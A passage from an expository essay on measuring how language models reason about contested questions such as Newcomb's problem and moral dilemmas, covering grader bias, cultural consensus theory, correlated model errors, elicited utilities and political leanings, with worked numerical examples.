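The low correlations could also come largely from method variance, meaning differences in how the reasoning was obtained and scored. The researchers graded the text that models produce before their final answer, but many developers of closed models release only a summary of that text, which may omit considerations the model covered. The open Qwen3 models, whose full reasoning was available, satisfied about 65% of the logical criteria. Longer texts also have more chances to meet a criterion. In the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families, the smallest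 model had the highest score, but after the researchers corrected for length, the largest did.

The sample is also small and fairly uniform. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.36 to 0.67. All 14 were recent reasoning models, whereas Cooper and colleagues' sample ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and that wider range makes a relationship with capability much easier to detect.

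Eleven models appear in both studies in some version. If both tests measure skill at reasoning about contested questions, models with a low ranking loss should satisfy more of *MoReBench*'s logical criteria. The correlation in the published figures is about 0.03. Eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and judging a critique is a different task from analysing a dilemma. Still, the figures show no sign that the two tests measure the same skill, and evaluators should not treat either score as a general measure of reasoning on questions without an answer key.

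Kilov and colleagues did not compare their results with mathematics or coding scores. In their first experiment, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, did no better than GPT-4o at identifying relevant features. In the second, neither model differed significantly from laypeople. These results are consistent with a gap between technical and moral skill, but two models are too few to establish one.

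### Graders who share the conclusion

Like the Argument Evaluation Test, all these methods rely on someone's judgment of quality, and graders may give higher marks to reasoning that supports what they already believe.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found signs of this in an AI grader. They were adapting a model's advice to different users' values and wanted to check that the advice remained logical. They told GPT-4o to grade how well the reasoning supported each recommendation, from 1 to 5, without rewarding or penalising the stance. When they used prompts to emphasise certain values, advice based on personal values such as achievement and power averaged 3.68, compared with 3.86 for advice based on social values such as care for others.

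Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the grader was partly penalising the values themselves, because they take the prompts to have changed which values the advice emphasised and not how the model reasoned. But a prompt can change both, since a model trained to be considerate may have had less practice at arguing for ambition and may do it less well. The gap of 0.18 therefore combines any bias in the grader with any real difference in quality.

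Human ratings give the researchers' interpretation some support. On average, 52 people rated the advice from the most strongly adapted model 3.88, while GPT-4o rated it 3.41. Their ratings of the unadapted model were much closer, at 4.10 and 3.97. However, these averages compare methods of adapting the model, not personal values with social ones. The human raters also hardly agreed (kappa = 0.10), so their ratings are a poor standard for judging the AI grader. The experts in *MoReBench* agreed far better, probably in part because they checked specific criteria instead of rating logic as a whole.

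To measure the bias directly, an evaluator can recruit graders from both camps and have all of them rate the same texts. These invented ratings are for one essay on each side of Newcomb's problem:

| | Essay for one box | Essay for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers' average rating | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Two-boxers' average rating | 0.60 | 0.65 |

One-boxers rate the one-boxing essay 0.25 higher than the other, while two-boxers rate it 0.05 lower. If both camps favour their own side equally, the essay's real advantage is the average of these two differences, 0.10, and each camp's bias is half the gap between them, 0.15. Huang uses the same arithmetic to separate a stance from the effect of a question's wording. A panel of only one-boxers would have put the essay's advantage at 0.25.

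A balanced panel does not guarantee a fair result, because the assumption of equal bias may be wrong. If only the one-boxers are biased, the two-boxers' ratings are correct and the two-boxing essay is better by 0.05. We cannot rule this out from the table alone.

Planted errors can help an evaluator choose between these explanations. The evaluator could insert the same kinds of mistakes into essays on both sides, such as a wrong expected value or a confusion between causing the prediction and being evidence of it. Both camps should accept that these are mistakes. If one-boxers overlook more of them in one-boxing essays, while two-boxers catch them equally often in both kinds of essay, that is evidence that the bias is mainly among one-boxers, and the evaluator can give two-boxers' ratings more weight.

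Discussion among raters is another remedy. Cooper and colleagues' raters settled most of their differences by pointing out what others had missed, and a rule against changing a score merely to agree gave some protection against conformity. An evaluator could use the same procedure with raters chosen because they disagree about the conclusion. Experts from both sides could also write the criteria together before anyone sees a model's answer, which would make it harder to reward a favoured conclusion.

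A panel of AI graders needs to be balanced as much as a panel of human graders does. Using models from several developers may not achieve this, because the models may all lean the same way. An evaluator could instead measure each model's stance and select graders from both sides. If too few models take one of the sides, the evaluator could fine-tune one copy of a grader toward each conclusion, then use the planted errors to check that both copies are still equally good at finding mistakes. Where the two copies still rate an essay very differently, the evaluator should publish both ratings, since an average would hide how much the score depends on the grader's view.

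## Can agreement among respondents replace an answer key?

Expert graders are scarce and may lean the same way, so evaluators sometimes use the majority answer of ordinary respondents as the answer key. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) names six benchmarks of culture and morality that do this, including Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, and objects that this treats disagreement as noise. A majority vote also gives someone who guesses as much weight as someone who knows the subject. Cultural consensus theory, from anthropology, addresses the guessing by estimating together the shared answers and how well each respondent knows them.

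### Knowledge inferred from agreement

An anthropologist who asks townspeople which diseases are contagious may not know what the town believes or which residents know those beliefs best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed inferring both from the pattern of agreement among the answers, since people who know the answers will agree with one another more often than people who guess, who will agree only by chance.

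The theory gives each respondent a "cultural competence" D, the probability that they know the shared answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess. On a true/false question, two respondents who both know the answer always match, and if either of them guesses they match half the time:

P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

Rearranging gives:

2 × P(match) − 1 = D₁D₂

The left side is their agreement corrected for guessing, which equals the product of the two competences. In an invented example, Ann and Ben match on 77% of questions, Ann and Cal on 63.5%, and Ben and Cal on 59%. The corrected agreements are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.18. Multiplying Ann's two corrected agreements and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.54 × 0.27 / 0.18 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6 and Cal's is 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3.

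These competences determine how much each answer counts. Including lucky guesses, Ann is right 95% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 65%. If Ann answers "true" while Ben and Cal answer "false", the odds in favour of "true" are (0.95/0.05) / (0.80/0.20 × 0.65/0.35), or about 2.6 to 1, so the method selects Ann's answer over the majority's.

A larger group has more pairs of respondents than unknown competences, so software estimates the competences that best fit all the pairs. This is factor analysis with respondents in place of tests. Each person's competence is their loading on a single factor, the shared answer key.

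Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who had answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with competences based on the real answer key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four students, two of them weak, it recovered 37. The full group's one error occurred because most students wrongly believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. The method cannot distinguish a mistake that most respondents share from knowledge.

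### One key, independent errors

The derivation assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone and that respondents err independently. It also assumes that all questions are equally hard, although simulations suggest that differences in difficulty matter little.

The formula above also works only if respondents who guess choose "true" and "false" equally often. Suppose two language models know nothing about a subject and each independently answers "true" 90% of the time. They will match on 82% of questions, which gives a corrected agreement of 0.64 and an estimated competence of 0.8 for each. Romney and colleagues note that researchers can avoid this error by using the covariance between respondents' answers instead of the share that match. Evaluators of language models should use the covariance, since many models are biased towards one answer word.

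Researchers check the assumption of a single key by looking at the factors. If it holds, every respondent should load positively on the first factor, and that factor should account for several times as much variance as the next. Romney and colleagues applied this check to people in a Guatemalan town who classified 27 diseases. When people judged whether each disease was contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%. When they judged whether it called for hot or cold remedies, the shares were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings. The researchers concluded that the townspeople had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

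### Dissent that looks like ignorance

On a contested question, well-informed respondents may be using different answer keys. Suppose three philosophers judge 40 statements about Newcomb's problem. Thirty concern what each decision theory recommends, and all three get them right. The other ten concern what a rational person should do. Two are one-boxers and agree on all ten, while the third is a two-boxer and gives the opposite answers.

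The one-boxers match each other on every statement, and each matches the two-boxer on 75%. The corrected agreements are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the one-boxers get a competence of 1 and the two-boxer gets 0.5, the same score as someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest. The method also puts the one-boxing answers in the key. If one of the one-boxers switched to two-boxing, the key would contain the two-boxing answers instead, and the remaining one-boxer would get the lower score.

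The factor check can miss this because agreement on the 30 uncontroversial statements hides the split. With eight one-boxers and two two-boxers, all the loadings are positive and the first eigenvalue is about six times the second (8.6 against 1.4). Researchers often accept a ratio above 3 as evidence of a single culture. On the ten contested statements alone, the camps would never match and their loadings would have opposite signs, so an evaluator should run the check on those statements separately. Romney and colleagues excluded "preference" data, which they said would need other kinds of models.

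### More than one key

Later versions of the theory allow several groups of respondents, each with its own key. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, prove that the correlation between two people's answers is then a product of three terms:

correlation = (first person's fit to their own key) × (second person's fit to their own key) × (correlation between the keys)

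If half of the 40 statements are true under each key, the one-boxing and two-boxing keys correlate at 0.5. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who each follow their own key perfectly therefore correlate at 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The low agreement now comes from the difference between the keys, so the two-boxer no longer looks ignorant.

In a simulation with three groups of 20 respondents and 30 questions, Anders and colleagues assigned all 60 respondents to the correct group. The estimated answer keys correlated with the true ones at 0.94 or more. They also analysed how important 66 real people thought 30 habits were for health, and settled on three groups of 39, 14 and 13 people. The two small groups cared much more than the large one about avoiding genetically modified food and periodically "detoxifying" the body. A member of a small group can get a high competence score by sharing that group's view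 of detoxifying, whether or not the view is correct.

The number of groups is uncertain too. Anders and colleagues warn that a small group, or one whose key resembles another's, may not produce a visible factor. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) used software to infer the number of groups in 40 sets of judgments on subjects such as jokes, food and faces. It found more than one group in every set, with an average of 4.8. But when they stopped allowing for differences in how widely people spread their ratings, it found one group instead of six in the judgments of leadership. How people use a rating scale can therefore affect how many "cultures" an analysis finds.

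Groups may also artificially divide a continuous range of opinion. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) used the method to sort 2,105 American adults into groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 by their answers to 62 questions. One group was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. A single scale from pessimism to optimism might describe those two groups just as well.

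On contested questions, the multi-key versions help identify a model's stance, since they show which group it answers with. They are less useful for measuring how well it reasons, because a one-boxer who repeats every standard one-boxing answer fits the one-boxers' key better than one who has found a good reason to depart from that key.

### Language models in the World Values Survey

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared ten language models with respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and several versions of Qwen. The comparison covered 12 domains and ten countries, five with little ethnic diversity (such as Japan and Greece) and five with more (such as Peru and the United States). Each model received six differently worded prompts, most of which asked how someone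 from the country would answer.

The researchers estimated one consensus for the people of each country and another for the models. They then compared the answers and the share of variance that each group's first factor explained, which indicates how strongly its members agree. These are averages for some of the domains:

| Domain | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Models' extra consensus | Matching answers, more diverse countries | Models' extra consensus |
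|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.12 | 80% | +0.23 |
| Religious values | 80% | +0.18 | 100% | +0.17 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.15 | 36% | +0.20 |
| Economic values | 32% | +0.08 | 28% | +0.14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 | 44% | −0.03 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but agreed with one another more than people do. On science and economics, they also agreed more than people do, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. On well-being, they agreed less than people do. Those questions are about how often a family has gone without necessities such as food or medicine, so the answers record experience rather than opinion.

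The design probably created some of the extra consensus. People answered for themselves, while most of the prompts asked the models about a typical citizen. People would also agree more if they were predicting the typical answer instead of giving their own opinions. The 60 sets of model answers for each country also came from only ten models.

Pothugunta and Lalor also analyzed models and people together and gave each a competence score. Some models scored higher than the average person in some domains. They warn that a high score means a respondent's answers are close to the majority's, not that the respondent knows the culture better. A program that always gave the most common answer would score very well. Their formula drops the minus sign from negative loadings, so a respondent who consistently opposed the consensus could also score high.

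The study assumed a single key for each country, even the diverse ones, and calculated it as a weighted average. If half a country answered 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answered 10, the "consensus" could be a 5 or 6 that nobody had chosen. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) had already introduced a version of the theory for such scales that allows several groups with different keys.

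### Asking respondents to predict one another

Another method can overrule a mistaken majority by asking respondents to predict how others will answer. For two-option questions, the rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predict (McCoy and Prelec, 2017, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*).

One of their examples asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. Suppose 70% say yes, and 80% would have said yes if it were the capital. If respondents know both rates but not which one applies, they will predict, on average, that about 75% of people say yes. "No" then gets 30% of the votes when people expected about 25%, so the rule correctly selects it.

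This rule works on a single question, whereas cultural consensus theory needs many to estimate who is competent. In seven studies on subjects such as art prices and skin lesions, McCoy and Prelec found that a statistical version of their approach performed well against other methods, including a form of consensus theory. But the approach assumes that some state of the world makes one answer correct, and that this state affects how many people give each answer.

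Without such a fact, the rule still selects an answer, but we have no special reason to accept it. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which about half the students surveyed would agree to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those students predicted that 61% of others would agree, while the students who would refuse predicted 30%. The average prediction was about 45%, so agreeing was more popular than predicted. We can learn something from this about how students judge one another, but not whether anyone ought to wear the sign. Similarly, if one-boxing got more votes than predicted, we would not learn from that whether to take one box.

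*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related method to language models, rewarding a model when its answer helps to predict another model's answer. Larger Llama 3.1 models got higher scores, and scores correlated with accuracy, which can only be measured on questions with correct answers. On a contested question, a model's answer can also help to predict other models' answers by expressing a leaning common among them.

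Asking a model to predict how opinion divides can still help an evaluator measure its competence, because the division is a matter of fact even when the question is contested. For example, a model that favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem should be able to estimate how many philosophers favour taking two. The evaluator would need surveys that the model has not memorised, and the result would measure only knowledge of the debate.

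### Models that make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors often fails for language models, because developers train them on similar data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the errors of three models correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. Combining the models raised accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas independent errors would have allowed a gain of about nine.

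Shared errors do more damage in consensus theory than in a simple vote, because they also inflate estimates of competence. Suppose three models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 true/false questions, share the same misconceptions about 30 others and guess on the last ten. Each pair will match on about 95 questions. The corrected agreement is then 0.90, and each model's estimated competence is about 0.95, even though it answers only about 65 questions correctly. The factor check would not reveal the problem, because the misconceptions are part of the models' single shared key.

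*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) provides an extreme case. One small Qwen model played four people from each of 20 countries and judged 310 moral scenarios per country. The four personas gave the same answer about 95% of the time. Every country's panel passed the test for a single culture, with a typical ratio of 23 between the first two eigenvalues. The test showed, as intended, that the personas were coherent, but they all shared one model's training. An evaluator who mistook them for independent respondents would have strong statistical evidence of a moral consensus that came from a single source.

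An evaluator can test how far to trust a panel's agreement by mixing in questions with known answers and comparing the key recovered from the panel's responses with the real one. If the panel confidently agrees on wrong answers to these questions, its agreement on contested questions deserves little weight. Agreement on the right answers is harder to interpret, because models that correctly state what every decision theory recommends may still agree on a contested question because they learned the same preference for one theory.

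## When abler models share a view, what explains it?

Models may agree more on a contested question as they become more capable. Suppose an evaluator measures skill and stance carefully and finds that abler models take one box in Newcomb's problem more often than weaker ones. Distinct traits can correlate, so this would not show that the stance test merely measures skill. The correlation could have at least four causes:

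- All the models favour one box, but weaker models misunderstand some items, which pulls their scores toward the middle.
- Developers train their models on similar text, and larger models absorb the opinions in it more fully.
- Developers train their newer models toward certain answers, and newer models also tend to be more capable.
- Abler models reason better about the puzzle, and better reasoning leads to one-boxing.

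These causes predict different results when an evaluator compares a base model with its post-trained version (the assistant that developers make from it), compares developers, or lets a model reason for longer:

| Cause | Base and post-trained versions | Equally skilled models from different developers | More reasoning on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Differ only if comprehension differs | Agree | Moves weaker models most |
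| Shared data | Both hold the view | Agree if their data are similar | Changes little |
| Developers' training | Only the post-trained version holds it | Differ if their training differs | Changes little |
| Better reasoning | Both hold it if they reason equally well | Agree | Moves models toward the view |

The causes can also work together. For example, long reasoning might bring out a leaning that a model learned from its training text.

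### Preferences that become more coherent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models' preferences become more coherent and more similar as capability rises. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes that included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers averaged the answers over both orders of each pair.

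They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

One test of coherence is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The utilities of abler models were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the main reason.

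Noise could produce the same convergence even if every model had identical preferences. If the estimated utilities had a reliability of 0.4 for weak models and 0.9 for strong ones, two weak models' estimates would correlate at about 0.4 and two strong models' at about 0.9. An evaluator can check for this by estimating each model's utilities twice, from separate halves of its answers, and using the agreement between the two estimates to correct the similarities between models for unreliability.

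Averaging over both orders adds to the problem, because a model that answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first gets a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference under this method. The crossed question forms showed that such a habit can hide a stance. More capable models may look more decisive partly because they have weaker habits of this kind.

Critics also pointed out that the question is ambiguous. A model asked which state of the world it "would prefer" might choose the news it would rather hear instead of the outcome it would bring about. This ambiguity matters for the paper's claim that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When a critic rewrote the options so that each stated who would be saved and who would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The researchers had found similar results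 with several other phrasings, but the size of these preferences evidently changes under some reasonable rewordings. Abler models may converge partly because they read an ambiguous question in the same way.

However, when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the preferences are not just an artefact of the letters A and B.

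### Separating errors from preferences

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to test whether weaker models merely make more errors. It estimates a model's preferences together with its mistakes, using choice tests adapted from research on people. With two options, its rule for choices gives:

P(choose x) = (1 − λ) × σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y)) + λ/2

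Here σ is the S-shaped function from the ability curve, β is how closely choices follow utility, and λ is the rate of lapses, in which the model picks at random. Suppose two models value x and y identically, and β times the difference in utility is 2. A model that never lapses chooses x 88% of the time, and one that lapses on half its choices chooses x 69% of the time. Lapses have the same effect on choices as misunderstanding the question and guessing evenly between the options. If estimated preferences still changed with capability after the evaluator had allowed for β and λ, such errors could not fully explain the change. But the rule assumes that lapses are random, so a habit of choosing the first option could still distort the estimates.

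A single utility function may also be the wrong description of a model's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that models' numerical judgments did not fit one. A fit would require, for example, that the difference between what someone would pay for two items equal the payment that would make them indifferent to swapping the items. The judgments were about what a person would want, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

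Coherent preferences also need not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility method on seven newer models, and the estimated utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

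AI judges preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work when asked, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Their work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did respond to some consequences. A shared ranking of outcomes is therefore evidence that models give similar answers, but weak evidence that they would pursue the same goals.

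### Political leanings from data and from post-training

If shared data explain why models hold the same view, that view should be common in the data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, checked this for three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training texts do not overlap. They used language models to classify samples from six datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by ratios of about 1.7 to 6.3.

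They also compared stances on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. They measured the data's stance on a policy as the number of documents supporting it minus the number opposing it, divided by the sum of the two. They measured the models' stances using 239 statements, each with 2,160 answers across different wordings and repeats. The two sets of stances correlated at 0.88, and the relationship was already present in most base models.

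With only eight issues, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation also cannot show that the documents caused the stances. More important for interpreting agreement between models, the three families' training texts express very similar stances on the eight issues, even though the texts do not overlap. Training two models on separate documents therefore doesn't make their opinions independent.

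Post-training seems to matter too. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found almost no overall political leaning in base models. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, moved models left in all three open families tested. This seems to be evidence that the leaning comes from developers' training rather than shared data, but these base models, like Rozado's, may have had the same leaning without being able to express it.

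The evidence on model size conflicts. *Only a Little to the Left* found that parameter count had little effect on political leaning among open instruction-tuned models, while *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models seemed to lean further left. It also found that answers were most left-libertarian in English and more centrist or right-leaning in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. If better reasoning were the main cause of the left lean, the language of the question should matter only through its effect on how well the model understands and reasons. Poor comprehension of Slovenian could explain a shift to the centre but not a shift to the right, because even guessing would not move a left-leaning model past the centre.

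Averages can also make models look more alike than they are. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scale as American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. Two models with the same average could disagree on most issues, so an evaluator should test each issue separately to see whether capability predicts a model's stance.

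### Moral judgments and model size

Larger models tend to agree more with people about moral dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. The gap between models' judgments and people's shrank with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.10, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the gap by about 21%. The trend mostly held within the DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families as well, so differences between developers do not explain all of it.

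This trend may reflect convergence on a moral view, but weaker models misunderstanding the questions would produce a similar one. A model that answers at random will be far from any clear human preference, and it will move closer as its answers become less random. Models with extended reasoning also gave answers closer to people's, and the effect was stronger in small models, as one would expect if reasoning mainly corrected misreadings.

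Model size does not fully explain performance even on tests with an answer key. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on moral judgment datasets in several languages. Larger models tended to do better, but Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger OLMo 2 32B. Some of the apparent effect of scale may therefore come from differences in training.

Capability cannot explain a view that models of every size hold. Kasat and colleagues report that models cluster at Kohlberg's highest stages of moral reasoning regardless of size. They reason that if moral reasoning developed with scale, larger models would move toward stage 4, where most human adults are. The clustering counts against scale as the cause, but stage 4 is an odd target because good reasoners need not agree with most adults.

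### Reasoning before and after a verdict

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. Models either reasoned before choosing or explained their choice afterwards. An AI judge labelled their reasons as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, or deontological, such as treating everyone equally.

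| Average across models | Reasoned first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequentialist reasons minus share of deontological ones | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Score for saving the larger group (1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When models reasoned before answering, they gave more deontological reasons but saved the larger group more often. The study classes appeals to equality as deontological, but models that made more of them also tended to save larger groups, perhaps because counting everyone equally favours the group with more people. The balance of a model's stated reasons is therefore a poor guide to which side it will take.

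The choices may have changed because reasoning led the models to care more about numbers, or because it helped them notice the numbers. Random choices would score 0.5, so a score of 0.64 could reflect some careless reading.

Samway and colleagues kept the model fixed by running each of two Qwen 3 models with its extended reasoning mode off and on. With the mode off, the models still reasoned briefly, as instructed. Extended reasoning moved the balance of reasons toward consequentialism by 0.17 in one model and 0.22 in the other. The scores for saving the larger group barely changed, but they were already above 0.9. Reasoning before a verdict had moved the average balance the other way, so these results do not support the general claim that more reasoning leads to one moral theory. The differences in both comparisons could also reflect how the models were trained or asked to write each kind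 of reasoning.

Across all the dilemmas, the balance between deontological and consequentialist reasons did not correlate significantly with models' MMLU scores (−0.23, p = 0.22). But abler models gave more deontological reasons than weaker ones when the groups were equal in size, and more consequentialist reasons when the sizes differed. Abler models seem to share a greater sensitivity to group size rather than allegiance to one theory. This could come from better reasoning or just from fewer misreadings.

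The study also compared two stages of post-training in four models. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and the second was direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After the second stage, the three larger models gave reasons that were more deontological by 0.05 to 0.15, while the smallest model's reasons became less deontological by 0.07. Both versions of each model could follow instructions, so this comparison is cleaner than one with a base model. The shifts are modest and come from only four models, but they suggest that post-training can change a model's moral reasoning without a change in its size.

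### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Comparing models from one developer can remove some differences in training, but a company's newest model differs from its older ones in intended values as well as capability. It is better to compare models of different sizes that the company released together and trained in the same way. It also helps to compare equally skilled models from different developers. In the study of 25 models playing games, models with similar strategic skill had very different cooperation rates, which suggests that the difference comes from training rather than reasoning.

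Developers can also deliberately change a model's preferences without making the model larger. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

To test whether reasons support a view, an evaluator could show a model the best opposing argument and, in a separate conversation, a flawed argument for the same conclusion. These invented rates of one-boxing show three possible results:

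| Model | No argument | Strong case for two boxes | Flawed case for two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to quality | 80% | 55% | 77% |
| Yields to any argument | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Does not move | 80% | 79% | 80% |

Only the model that responds to the quality of the arguments gives evidence that reasons influence its view. A model that yields to any argument may be deferring to the user, so the evaluator should not present the argument as the user's own opinion. The model that does not move is the hardest to interpret. Training may have fixed its answer, or its training text may have included the strong argument, so that its view already reflects it. Testing it with newly written arguments would help distinguish these explanations. The evaluator should run the same test on two-boxers, and raters from both camps should agree beforehand on which arguments are flawed.

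A stronger test would combine these methods. The evaluator could again fine-tune copies of several base models toward opposite conclusions, but let each copy reason for different lengths of time. Suppose the one-boxing copies drift toward two-boxing as they reason, the two-boxing copies don't change, and the drift is greatest in the most capable models. Developers' training could not easily explain this, because the evaluator's fine-tuning pushed the copies in opposite directions. Shared training data could still explain it, since long reasoning might bring back a view that the base model had learned. To rule that out, the evaluator would need base models trained on text that excludes the debate over Newcomb's problem, which would be expensive.

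### Newcomb's problem among specialists

Philosophers show a similar correlation between expertise and stance. Among the 1,071 philosophers in the 2020 survey's Newcomb results, only 39% favoured two boxes, while 31% favoured one. PhilPeople excluded another 714 respondents, who skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the survey, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. If they were a random sample of their field, the 95% confidence interval for two-boxing would run from about 59% to 83%.

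Misunderstanding could explain part of the gap, as it may explain some one-boxing among non-philosophers. But decision theorists also read the same literature and learn from one another, much as language models share training data. People may choose the field because they already find causal reasoning natural, or do better in it if they agree with their teachers. Similar selection seems plausible in ethics, since people who doubt that there are moral facts may be less likely to specialize in it. In the departments that the commentary focuses on, 74% of specialists in normative ethics accepted moral realism, the view that there are such facts, compared with 62% of philosophers overall.

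The commentary's author thinks the decision theorists are badly wrong, and suggests, with low confidence, that philosophers in some other fields do better because they have had less exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy. Specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one box by 41% to 29%, but there were only 17 of them. Someone who prefers two-boxing could use the same correlation between expertise and two-boxing to argue that expertise helps.

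Disagreement among specialists limits what the correlation can prove. About ten of the 48 decision theorists favoured one box, and they presumably know the standard arguments for two. The percentages don't show whether they are making a mistake that most of their colleagues avoid or whether expertise is compatible with both answers.

A person's stance is also a poor sign of expertise. By these figures, decision theorists make up about 8% of the two-boxers in the survey and 3% of the one-boxers, so someone who guessed that a two-boxer was a decision theorist would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. An evaluator who treated a stance popular among able models as a mark of competence would make a similar mistake, and would penalise the able models that dissent.

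### Is convergence evidence that a view is correct?

A defender of convergence can accept all this and still argue that agreement among competent reasoners is some evidence for their view. Competent people are better at noticing when an argument fails. If they examine the arguments on both sides and mostly reach the same view, a natural explanation is that the arguments for it are better. A few dissenters weaken this evidence but do not eliminate it.

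Agreement could be very strong evidence if the reasoners were independent. Suppose each of 45 decision theorists has a 60% chance of answering Newcomb's problem correctly, whichever answer is correct, and decides independently. If 35 chose two boxes and 10 chose one, the evidence would favour two boxes by 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000 to 1. But if their errors had an average correlation of 0.4, the 45 would be worth only about 2.4 independent people. Shrinking the 25-vote margin in the same proportion leaves odds of less than 2 to 1.

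Language models are probably even less independent of one another than philosophers are. Ceron and colleagues found similar stances in separate training datasets, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. A hundred able models that favour taking one box could therefore provide little more evidence than one such model.

Another objection is that competence on questions with known answers may not carry over to contested ones. A model may calculate expected values perfectly but have no special insight into whether news value or causal effect should guide a choice. The defender can reply that arguments about that question also contain checkable steps, and that a model that catches more mistakes in them should be more reliable overall. This reply is persuasive when the dispute depends on such mistakes, but much less so when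 both sides reason correctly from different intuitions.

On some moral questions, there may also be no fact to converge on. About a quarter of the philosophers surveyed rejected moral realism. If they are right, abler models might still converge because they apply shared values more consistently. The models' agreement would then be useful evidence about what those values imply, but it would give someone who rejects the values little reason to change their mind.
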